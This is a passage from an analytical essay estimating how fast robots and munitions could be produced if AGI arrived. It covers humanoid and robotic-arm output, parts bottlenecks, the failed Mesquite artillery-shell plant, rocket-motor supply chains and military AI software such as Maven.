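| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

For a weapons factory, the third row may matter more than the first, because in Binder's breakdown existing arms and grippers could do most of the hands-on factory work if an AGI controlled them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts 2025 installations a little higher, at over 600,000. Factories already have five million robots, a hundred times the number of humanoids that companies will make in 2026. Many would need cameras before an AI could make much use of them, but cameras are far easier to make than robots.

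The federation expects installations to reach only 806,000 in 2029. That forecast assumes no sudden jump in what robots can do.

### Why the humanoid trend is a weak guide

Denain and Rivière calculate that humanoid output would reach about 75 million a year in 2031 if it kept doubling at its recent pace, but they don't trust this figure. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts a little over 510,000 in 2030.

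Humanoid robot shipments were still growing fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year and projects more than 50,000 for the full year. That is about three times the 2025 total, or a doubling roughly every seven months. Shipments for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), so the projection looks likely to hold.

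More than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Entertainment demand is weak evidence of how fast output would grow if factories wanted humanoids for real work. Growth could slow once entertainment buyers have enough robots, or it could speed up a great deal.

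The shipment counts are also unreliable. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the same six months: 19,100 worldwide, 22,000 worldwide, and over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

### What happened in past emergencies

Capable robots would create a surge in demand, so Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after each surge. The last column is the second factor divided by the first.

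| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

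To apply this to robots, let g be the factor by which output grows each year now, and s the acceleration. The new doubling time in months is

d = 12 ln 2 / ln(sg)

Quadruped output grows about 2.3-fold a year. With s between 1.4 and 2.2, it would double every five to seven months instead of every ten. For robotic arms, whose output now grows by about 9% a year, the same formula gives a doubling time of ten to 20 months. Annual output would then rise from 600,000 arms to between two and eight million after three years.

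The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. Leaving out rubber is reasonable, because the industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. I am less sure about leaving out drones, because they are the only robots in the table. But drone makers started in small workshops and reached more than two million drones a year, so their low figure doesn't mean that production was hard to expand.

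Wartime also may not be a good comparison. A government at war can order a car company to make tanks. A robot that could replace a worker would attract far more private money than any of these products did, but private investors can't requisition factories.

Denain and Rivière then work through an example in which the surge comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months. This fits the 2026 figures quite well, since output in the third quarter ran at about 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would raise that to roughly 220,000 by the end of 2027. Three years of accelerated growth then multiplies output by about 45 to 170, and they round the result to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

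### Building the factories

Historical growth rates don't show what would slow robot production in particular. The first constraint is factory floor space. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is about the best China could do for a robot factory. Ten to 12 months is more usual there, and a comparable project in most Western countries takes two years or more.

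Western companies can save time by refitting a car plant, which takes six to ten months. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Tesla is now converting a car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid.

Making ten million humanoids a year would take a large but not absurd amount of factory space. Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 robots a year in its 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière assume it could make about 6,000, or 0.09 per square foot, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, ten million robots would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

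This estimate relies on a target that Agility has not come close to meeting. Its factory makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so at today's rate the same output would need at least 12 times as much space. Low demand probably explains much of the shortfall. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in six months, so companies can build them by the thousand.

Labor wouldn't be the main problem even if the workforce estimate is several times too low, because most of the jobs need little advanced training and people could learn them while the factory was being built. Companies could also start building factories before robots are good enough, as Tesla is doing, so that some of the construction time wouldn't add to the delay.

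### Which parts would run out first

A robot factory is no use without parts. For each part i, let Qᵢ be the number the world makes in a year and nᵢ the number in one robot. The most robots anyone could build is then

N = min(Qᵢ / nᵢ)

that is, the lowest of these ratios. Cameras come nowhere near setting the limit, since the world makes seven billion a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful too.

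Reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, are the scarcest. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, the type that carries heavy loads in joints such as the thigh. Denain and Rivière's humanoid has six, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The cycloidal type, common in elbows, gives the same answer, with two million made and four in each robot. Other parts would become scarce soon afterward:

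| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

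The limit of 500,000 is about ten times the output Counterpoint expects for 2026. It is generous in one way, because it was calculated by assuming that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids. Industrial arms need reducers too, so a country that wanted more of both would have to divide the supply.

Better hands would lower the limit on production. This calculation assumes a fairly cheap robot with simple hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most companies used hands like Tesla's, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, and finger reducers are so small that existing suppliers may not have the equipment to make them. Many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, though routing cables through a missile might.

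Suppliers can expand. Reducers need precision of micrometers, rather than the nanometers computer chips require, and don't have to be made in a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. With a surge, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for five to 15 million humanoids a year. But making even five million a year would also require four times as many torque sensors as the world makes now. Public data on these parts are poor, and actual production may be higher than the table implies.

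### Production outside China

These are all world totals, which would be misleading in a war between countries that now trade with each other. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100 for the first half of 2026, so manufacturers outside China shipped fewer than 600. The gap is smaller for industrial robots but still large. Chinese factories installed 354,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and American factories installed about 38,500. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China.

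These figures are for finished robots, and China's share of the parts may be different. Japanese companies are the established makers of reducers, but Chinese competitors are investing heavily and accepting lower profits. The Chinese companies also work close to the companies that assemble and use the robots, so they can improve a design much faster.

Other countries are also vulnerable because most small, powerful motors contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes the great majority of those magnets. The table's limit for servo motors is based on finished motors, so it would be far too high for a country that lost access to the magnets.

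If the rest of the world makes about 1,200 humanoids a year now and increases output as fast as the United States increased fighter production, it would take six and a half years to reach a million a year. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because one converted car plant could add tens of thousands of robots at once. But the plant would still need reducers, motors and magnets, and a country that first had to build the industries that make them could easily lose several years. A robotics bottleneck could therefore last much longer for the United States than for China, even if American companies had the better AI.

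### How many by the end of 2030?

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts to estimate annual production rates at the end of 2030, again assuming that demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

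The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million that wartime growth rates would give, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts. Drone production can grow faster because it doesn't need purpose-built factories, and drones' scarcest parts are propellers and possibly chips.

The number of robots at work depends on how many have been built and how long each one lasts. Suppose output stays at 200,000 a year through 2028, then grows at a constant percentage rate to reach five million a year by the end of 2030. Companies would have built only about three million robots from 2028 through 2030. Once output levels off, the number of working robots is annual output multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. Five million a year would sustain 15 million robots that last three years, but only five million that last one.

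Three million robots are far too few to run a whole economy, but they could be plenty for an arms industry if a government directed the first ones built to munitions factories. In that case, how quickly engineers can install the robots may matter more than how many there are.

These estimates assume that humans manage the expansion, without AI to find suppliers, design production lines or direct construction. They also mostly leave out robots that build more robots, which would matter only after the first large batches. Both omissions lead the estimates to understate how fast robots could be produced in a world that already has AGI.

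### A billion a year

Todd arrives at a much higher number, a billion humanoids a year within about five years, by comparing robots with cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of finished machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if car factories could turn out half as much weight in robots, they would produce

0.5 × 135 billion / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

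which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd also says it could take much longer, and asks readers who know about manufacturing how realistic the conversion is.

Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Building a billion humanoids to Denain and Rivière's parts list would require six billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times current output. A converted car plant provides a building, trained workers and an assembly line, but it can't supply those reducers. One reader who replied to Todd made a similar point about suppliers and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

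Another objection in Todd's exchange with readers, that batteries for a billion robots would need ten times the world's current lithium production, looks too high. A robot that uses 0.3 kilowatts, Todd's figure for Optimus, could run for almost seven hours on a two-kilowatt-hour battery. A billion such batteries would hold two billion kilowatt-hours, about as much as the world's battery factories now produce in a year. Doubling battery production would be hard, but much easier than multiplying reducer production by 2,000.

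The growth rate is also hard to believe. Todd started from 10,000 robots a year, so reaching a billion a year in five years means growing tenfold every year. American tank production, the fastest-growing of the wartime weapons cases, grew about 4.5-fold a year at its peak. At that rate, robot production would reach about 18 million a year after five years. Todd acknowledged in the discussion that wartime industry had not quite managed tenfold growth for that long, but guessed that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history. One reader expected production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Nobody has tested these guesses, and growth that fast would require new ways of making gears as well as better management.

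### How quickly would robots get cheaper?

Todd expects enormous demand because robots should become very cheap. The reasoning relies on a learning curve, also called Wright's law after the engineer who described it for airplanes in 1936. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the standard form. If c₀ is the cost of a unit after z₀ units have been made in total, the cost after z units is

c = c₀(z/z₀)^(−α)

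and each doubling of z cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), known as the learning rate. Todd uses a rate of 20%, as in solar power, and starts from $100,000 per humanoid. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11, so the cost falls to roughly $10,000.

Todd counts doublings of yearly output, whereas Wright's law counts doublings of all the units ever made. This makes little difference while output is rising steadily, because the two then grow at about the same pace. The learning rate matters much more, and Todd notes that it ranges from 5% to 40% in other industries. After ten doublings, a robot would cost about $60,000 at a 5% learning rate and $600 at 40%.

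Production probably doesn't cause all of the decline, either. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government's needs largely determined how much factories made. They found that experience and general technical progress contributed about equally to falling costs. If only half of Todd's decline came from experience, a rushed thousandfold expansion would bring the cost down to about $33,000, although AI might speed up the technical progress behind the other half.

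Some humanoids already cost less than that. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $300 million for AgiBot in the first half of 2026. Dividing that by 9,700 humanoids gives about $31,000 each, and the true average price is probably lower because the company has other income. But many of these robots perform in shows, so their price is a poor guide to the cost of a robot strong and reliable enough for a munitions plant.

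An army can afford to pay more for robots than a warehouse operator can. A $100,000 robot running around the clock for three years would cost less than $4 an hour, before maintenance and electricity. At a quarter of human speed, that would be about $15 for each hour of human work replaced. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which one reader thought far too little for a machine that runs constantly. But a government at war would probably pay several times as much if it could get the robots.

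## Why munitions factories are hard to expand and automate

A munitions plant with ample funding and robots can still fail to produce weapons. The US Army paid General Dynamics, one of the world's largest arms companies, $533 million for a highly automated artillery-shell plant in Mesquite, Texas. The plant opened in May 2024 but had not made a usable shell body by March 2026.

### What the Army ordered in Mesquite

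When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 shells a month for its standard 155mm howitzers. The Army aimed to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025. Mesquite's three production lines were supposed to make 30,000 of the steel shell bodies, which other plants would fill with explosive.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica reconstructed what happened from company documents, photographs, videos and interviews with 36 current and former employees of General Dynamics and the government. The company already made shell bodies in Scranton, Pennsylvania, where presses shape hot steel. It could have copied that plant, but it proposed equipment from the Turkish company Repkon instead. Repkon's process adds a step called flow-forming, in which a fast-spinning machine squeezes and rolls the metal like clay on a potter's wheel. The same machines could make shells of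 several sizes. More importantly, Repkon had a complete line ready to sell, whereas General Dynamics would have had to buy traditional equipment piece by piece.

Repkon had designed the line for an older shell made of a different steel. Four former officials said the equipment had never made the newer shell the Army wanted. Repkon said other countries were using such lines for the older shell, but it would not let the Americans inspect them, citing its customers' privacy. The Army still awarded the first contract in November 2022, without competing bids. It ordered three lines, although General Dynamics had proposed one, and did not ask for proof that the equipment could make an acceptable shell. The Army told ProPublica that formal testing was impossible until all the machinery was in place.

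General Dynamics then missed eight deadlines and two scheduled first article tests, in which a manufacturer shows that a new line's output meets the specification. In August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines.

### What failed

Former workers said robot arms carrying steel blocks heated to 1,800°F got covered in oil and repeatedly caught fire. Some arms swung into nearby machines or dropped steel on the floor. The presses were a bigger problem because they misshaped nearly every shell, and workers regularly hit them with sledgehammers to keep them going. The flow-forming machine often cracked the steel. The control cabinets of critical machines regularly reached 140°F, and the building's foundations seemed to be sinking. Repkon refused to share the passwords for important equipment.

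General Dynamics says ProPublica's reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances", but it did not specify any errors when ProPublica asked. The Defense Department's inspector general also found that the plant had made no acceptable parts. The inspector general traced the failure to the attempt to adapt equipment for the older shell, according to *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (Peck, 2026). Army ammunition officials had called the plant a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity", according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). They took the risk because they expected adapting an available line to be faster than getting new equipment for the newer shell.

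The last two columns below are judgments about what could have prevented each failure.

| What failed | Better robots | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arms hit machines and dropped steel | Probably, with cameras and force sensors | Probably, by controlling those robots |
| Arms caught fire | Partly, with heat-resistant parts | Perhaps, by spotting the oil hazard in the design |
| Presses and flow-forming ruined the steel | No | Perhaps, with data from trials on the new steel |
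| Controls overheated, foundations shifted | No | Partly, by checking the building's design |
| The Army bought three unproven lines | No | Unlikely, because officials knew about the risk |
| Repkon withheld passwords and information | No | No |

Perfect robots would therefore have made almost no difference to output, because the presses would still have ruined each block. If the presses had worked, General Dynamics could have slowed down, reprogrammed or replaced the robots and still made some shells.

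AGI would have been more likely to help with the steel. It might have simulated how the metal would behave in Repkon's machines and suggested different settings, but it would have needed measurements first. A trial of a few shell bodies on a single machine would have given the Army much the same warning without AI. AI might have helped most by finding a quicker way to get conventional presses, which would have left the Army with little reason to buy an unproven line.

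### A second attempt, with AI

The Army lifted its stop-work order on April 3, 2026, after eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026). In June, Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026) reported that General Dynamics would put in its own money and end the partnership with Repkon.

General Dynamics is now replacing most of Repkon's equipment with traditional machines like the ones in Scranton. It has also brought in Deterrence, a three-year-old company that promises factories that "learn, adapt, and scale in real time" but had never had a Pentagon contract, according to ProPublica. Former workers doubted that AI could do much for a plant where so little worked. If the restart succeeds, it will probably be mostly because of the conventional presses.

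General Dynamics expects to start production in 2027, and the Army has lowered its target for the plant from 30,000 bodies a month to 20,000. The Army says it will recover its money through discounts on future orders. The same General Dynamics division has received $2.5 billion in other contracts since the Army stopped work on the two lines, so it has lost little business because of the failure.

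### From shell bodies to finished shells

Mesquite accounts for a little under half of the Army's shortfall. These were the rates at all four plants that make the shell bodies, from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026):

| Plant | Operator | Bodies a month, March 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | General Dynamics | 21,000 | 21,000 |
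| Scranton, Pennsylvania | General Dynamics | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | IMT Group | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | General Dynamics | 0 | 30,000 |

Scranton uses the traditional method and still missed its target by 20,000 because of problems upgrading its equipment. New machinery can cause long delays even without an ambitious robot system. But Wilkes-Barre met its target under the same company, so General Dynamics' management can't fully explain the delays either.

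In March 2026 the Army as a whole was producing 36,000 finished shells a month, 2.6 times as many as in 2022. That is growth of about 27% a year, much slower than the combined American and European rate that Denain and Rivière found.

The inspector general names metal parts as the limiting factor. But the rates in the table add up to 46,000, which is 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so a later step may also have held up production. After the metalwork, a plant has to fill the shell bodies with explosive, assemble the shells and pack them. The Army is modernizing a plant in Iowa and adding two more, in Arkansas and Kansas. It expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, according to Altman.

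That won't mean 140,000 shells. As with robots and their parts, the scarcest input sets the limit. If the three working plants hit their targets but Mesquite makes nothing, the Army gets

min(71,000 bodies, 140,000 fillings) = 71,000 shells a month

and half of the filling capacity stands idle. Robots that filled shells faster would only increase the idle share. To reach 100,000, the Army is counting on 20,000 bodies from Mesquite and another 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028, more than three years after the original deadline. The inspector general complained that the Army had given no details of how Mesquite would get there.

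Europe has the opposite problem. Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), a small specialist tracker, finds that European companies are expanding their forges faster than the chemical plants that supply explosives and propellant, and that deliveries are far below announced capacity. The United States is also short of explosives plants. The Army has awarded $435 million, again without competition, for a new factory to make TNT, the main explosive in these shells. The contractor began as Repkon's American offshoot but says it is now completely separate.

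Russia increased its output faster by first using capacity it already had. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that Russia has raised production of large-caliber ammunition several times over since 2022, and that the first increase came mainly from restarting idle capacity. A country needs workers or robots to run its spare presses, but if it has no spare presses, it has to wait for new ones first.

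### Rocket motors and their suppliers

A guided missile also needs a rocket motor and guidance electronics. The number of American companies making solid rocket motors fell from six in 1995 to two in 2017, according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026). Those two now belong to Northrop Grumman and L3Harris. Several newer companies are entering the business, but Chris Kubasik, the head of L3Harris, argues that they will have to wait behind existing customers for the same nozzles, igniters and cases. Bret Perry of Anduril, one of the new entrants, thinks there are enough suppliers for three or four large motor makers. Each view favors the speaker's own company, but both treat the supply of parts as the limit on expansion.

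The shortages are worst among the chemicals and materials. Only one American company makes ammonium perchlorate, a key propellant ingredient. *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers*, by the consultancy AlixPartners, reports that only one manufacturer is qualified to supply the necessary aluminum powder, and that nobody in the United States currently makes the material for the narrowest part of the nozzle. The same few suppliers provide materials for the motors of shoulder-fired missiles, air-defense interceptors and nuclear missiles, so a failure at one of them can delay many weapons at once.

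Replacing a supplier is slow. A propellant may have 10 to 12 balanced ingredients, and if one is no longer available, the manufacturer may have to redevelop the mixture and then requalify the propellant, the motor and the missile. Helicon Chemical, a small company in Florida, wants to become the second supplier of a common binder, the ingredient that holds the propellant together. It expects to need 18 months to two years after funding arrives to qualify its production and start deliveries. In January 2026 it was still waiting for $15 million from the Pentagon. AI might shorten the development work, but robots can't help Helicon with production until it can afford to build the factory.

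Labor doesn't seem to be the main constraint at some of these suppliers. L3Harris says that after it paid for new tooling at a company that makes motor cases, monthly output rose by 1,000%, or elevenfold. Tooling and fixtures also helped raise a nozzle supplier's capacity 4.5-fold. These are L3Harris's own figures, and the starting numbers may have been small, but the suppliers are unlikely to have increased their workforces that much. Anduril made another quick gain when it noticed that one of its nozzle suppliers already had the machinery to make motor cases. Its engineers taught the supplier to make them, and Anduril has since test-fired motors with those cases. AGI could search the whole industry for other suppliers whose existing machinery could make needed parts.

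Robots could be valuable in explosives work even if they didn't raise output. In October 2025 an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee, which supplied the rocket-motor industry, killed 16 people. It started in an area where workers mixed and heated explosives. Remotely operated machines could keep people out of such buildings before autonomous robots are reliable enough to work there. This would save lives, but an explosion would still destroy the building and cut off the supply.

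The defense software company Govini says it had already used its data to identify Accurate Energetic Systems as a risk, because few other companies could make the same products. If so, software could already find some weak points in the supply chain, and the harder part was paying for a second supplier that would have been largely idle in peacetime.

### One interceptor: the PAC-3 MSE

The PAC-3 MSE is a missile that the Patriot air-defense system fires at incoming missiles and aircraft. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts production capacity at about 600 a year in 2026. Lockheed Martin, which makes the missile, is supposed to reach a capacity of 2,000 a year by 2030. That requires growth of about 35% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Actual deliveries may be lower than capacity.

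Demand has grown much faster than that. The Pentagon asked for 341 of these missiles in its 2026 budget and 3,203 in its 2027 budget. The 2027 request alone would take more than five years to fill at current capacity, even if no other country bought any. As of August 2026, 92% of the missiles in that request depended on a spending bill that Congress had not passed.

In July, Lockheed received a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to expand production, and it plans to increase jobs by 50% at its plant in Camden, Arkansas. Output is supposed to more than triple, so the company seems to be relying mainly on better equipment and a larger supply of parts. The comparison between jobs and output is rough because the Camden plant also makes other weapons.

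Boeing makes the missile's seeker, the electronics in its nose that find the target. Lockheed has given Boeing a $14.7 billion contract to triple seeker output (Singsit, 2026, *Boeing nets $14.7bn contract to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*). Until Boeing increases its output, a faster assembly line in Camden would soon run out of seekers. Missile guidance systems also need rare-earth magnets, so they depend on China just as robot motors do. American production of rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 tons in 2025, according to CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, but CSIS expects a secure supply outside China to take several more years.

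Carmakers can take over some of the simpler stages. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in September that GM Defense, part of General Motors, had delivered its first parts for the PAC-3 MSE in less than a month. This is Lockheed's own claim, and a first delivery is weak evidence of how many parts GM can make each month. But the quick delivery suggests that for some parts the slow step may be finding and hiring a suitable factory, which AI could help with immediately.

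Advanced missiles of this kind take 25 to 51 months to manufacture from the date of the order, and much of that time is spent waiting for parts. If an order takes 36 months and final assembly takes three of them, robots that assembled the missile instantly would cut the wait by only 8%. They could have a larger effect on the number of missiles made each year if assembly was the stage that limited output.

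### What the newer automated plants have produced

Several American companies want to avoid these problems by building new factories and designing weapons that are easier to make, but their results so far are much smaller than their plans.

Anduril opened a rocket-motor plant in Mississippi in August 2025 and said it would make up to 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. CSIS repeats this target but gives no production figure. Perry's test firings show that Anduril can make working motors, but not that it can make thousands a year.

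In May 2026, Anduril also agreed to supply a low-cost cruise missile, the Barracuda-500M. CSIS expects the first 1,000 in 2027. The Tomahawk, an older and more capable cruise missile, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. If Anduril keeps to its schedule, that will be good evidence that simplifying a missile's design can save more time than using robots to build an older design could. But in mid-2026, CSIS found that cheaper alternatives to the missiles used up in the war with Iran were not yet in production.

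Hadrian, another young American company, runs automated factories for an earlier stage of production, machining metal parts for aerospace and defense companies. Computer-controlled tools already do most of this cutting, so Hadrian's approach is less risky than using an unproven process to shape hot steel. It could relieve a shortage of machinists, but it would not increase the supply of propellant.

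Ursa Major, a new rocket-motor company, is trying to remove bottlenecks through design. It plans to use fewer propellant ingredients across its range of motors and to replace steel cases, which are hard to buy, with composite ones. An AI that was good enough at engineering could help with this kind of redesign without better robots, but the new motors would still need to pass their tests.

### When more workers would help

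A second shift or robots can quickly raise output at a plant that has spare machines and parts but only enough people for one shift. But the United States has little spare machinery. Mark Cancian of CSIS told Federal News Network (2026) that after the Cold War the country expected short regional wars and built its arms industry to produce efficiently at peacetime rates. At Mesquite, so few shells passed inspection that many workers had nothing to do.

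Skilled workers are harder to replace than assembly staff, since learning to keep an old press running may take years. AI could record that knowledge and guide less experienced workers, which would ease the shortage before robots could do the repairs themselves.

Unsteady orders are much of the reason munitions factories are hard to expand, and automation could make them more damaging. Rumbaugh and Karako's *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense* names swings in demand as one of the main obstacles to higher production, although the report received funding from three companies that would benefit from steadier orders. When orders stop, a company can lay off workers, but it still has to pay for its robots. A robot line that can make only one type of missile is therefore a risky investment. General-purpose robots would reduce the risk because their owner could move them to another product.

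Better planning would help too. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what its forces need, and had put no office in charge of fixing the shortages. Officials told GAO that the push for more 155mm shells was a reaction to events and wasn't based on the department's total requirement. The Pentagon could therefore end up with too much of one munition and too little of another. *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon largely agreed with GAO's recommendations. AI could draft an overall plan quickly, but somebody would need the authority to carry it out.

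Nobody has measured how much of each bottleneck robots could remove, so the middle column below gives rough judgments, assuming the robots are reliable enough for factory work.

| Bottleneck | Share of the problem that robots could relieve | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shell bodies | Small to moderate: loading, inspection and upkeep | Presses that work and a proven process |
| Explosives and propellant | Small for output, large for workers' safety | Chemical plants and second suppliers |
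| Rocket-motor cases and nozzles | Moderate | Tooling, materials and more suppliers |
| Seekers and other electronics | Moderate: wiring and assembly | Components, magnets and test equipment |
| Final assembly | Large, if parts are available | A steady supply of every part |
| Acceptance tests | Small | Sample weapons, test sites and approval |
| Long waits for machinery | Small at first, larger once robots help to build machine tools | Early orders and spare capacity |
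| Shortage of skilled workers | Moderate to large | AI guidance and records of what experts know |
| Unsteady orders and poor planning | Almost none | Long-term funding and an office in charge |

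## Military gains that need few or no new robots

Shortages of presses, rocket motors and seekers delay a military capability only if it requires more of them. Software that improves existing forces doesn't, and neither do small drones that people can assemble in a workshop. AI could also raise output at existing factories by directing the people who work there. These possibilities are the strongest argument that a lack of robots does little to delay military AI.

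### Software for existing forces

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources for US commanders and helps them choose targets faster. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes its effects in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. An intelligence official's figures suggest that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day without AI and 1,000 with software that recognizes objects in images. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised this to 5,000.

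Maven has also spread quickly, because a new user needs only an account and a computer. It grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By comparison, Lockheed's plan for the Patriot interceptor would double production capacity every 2.3 years. In May 2025, the Pentagon had prepared for Maven's growth by raising the ceiling on Palantir's contract by $795 million (DefenseScoop 2025).

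None of these gains had to wait for AGI. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that American forces used Maven's image recognition in the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The delay from AGI to this capability is therefore negative.

Faster targeting isn't necessarily better, and Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has made it more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. During that raid, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.

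In the war with Iran, American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is 7% of the 5,000 a day they could supposedly process, so something other than target processing probably limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft and weapons, the time commanders took to approve strikes, or a lack of targets worth hitting. Steckler also notes that American forces struggled to achieve favorable strategic results through the bombing.

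AI can help with planning and cyber operations much as it helps with intelligence analysis, because most of the work happens on computers. Software can also improve weapons that an army already has. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Such guidance can keep a drone heading for its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

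Suppose an army has 1,000 drones that cost $500 each. If 15% reach their targets, 150 get through. If adding a $300 guidance module to each drone raises the share to 75%, 750 get through, which would otherwise take 5,000 drones. The modules cost $300,000, while the extra 4,000 drones would cost $2 million. Better guidance here gets as many drones through as a fivefold increase in production, although the modules still have to be manufactured. A drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and Steckler says the precision of these strikes remains low.

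Nearly all of these drones still have human pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Full autonomy is harder for small drones because they cannot carry large batteries or powerful computers. The best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. An AGI in a data center could not get around this by flying the drone remotely, because jamming would cut its link as it does a human pilot's, but it might design a much better small model.

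### Why adoption is slow anyway

Steckler lists eight kinds of barriers to military AI, and only one, industrial capacity, is mainly about factories. Several of the others affect software as much as drones.

Data is one limit on these gains. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that its data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered across the service and unlabeled. The Navy records only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. AI could quickly sort and label the Army's files, but it can't recover measurements that nobody saved.

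Procurement can also delay the delivery of new weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon started a program called Replicator to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades, a one-way attack drone that costs about $100,000. Two officials involved blamed bureaucracy for the shortfall. The money came from the existing budgets of the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones.

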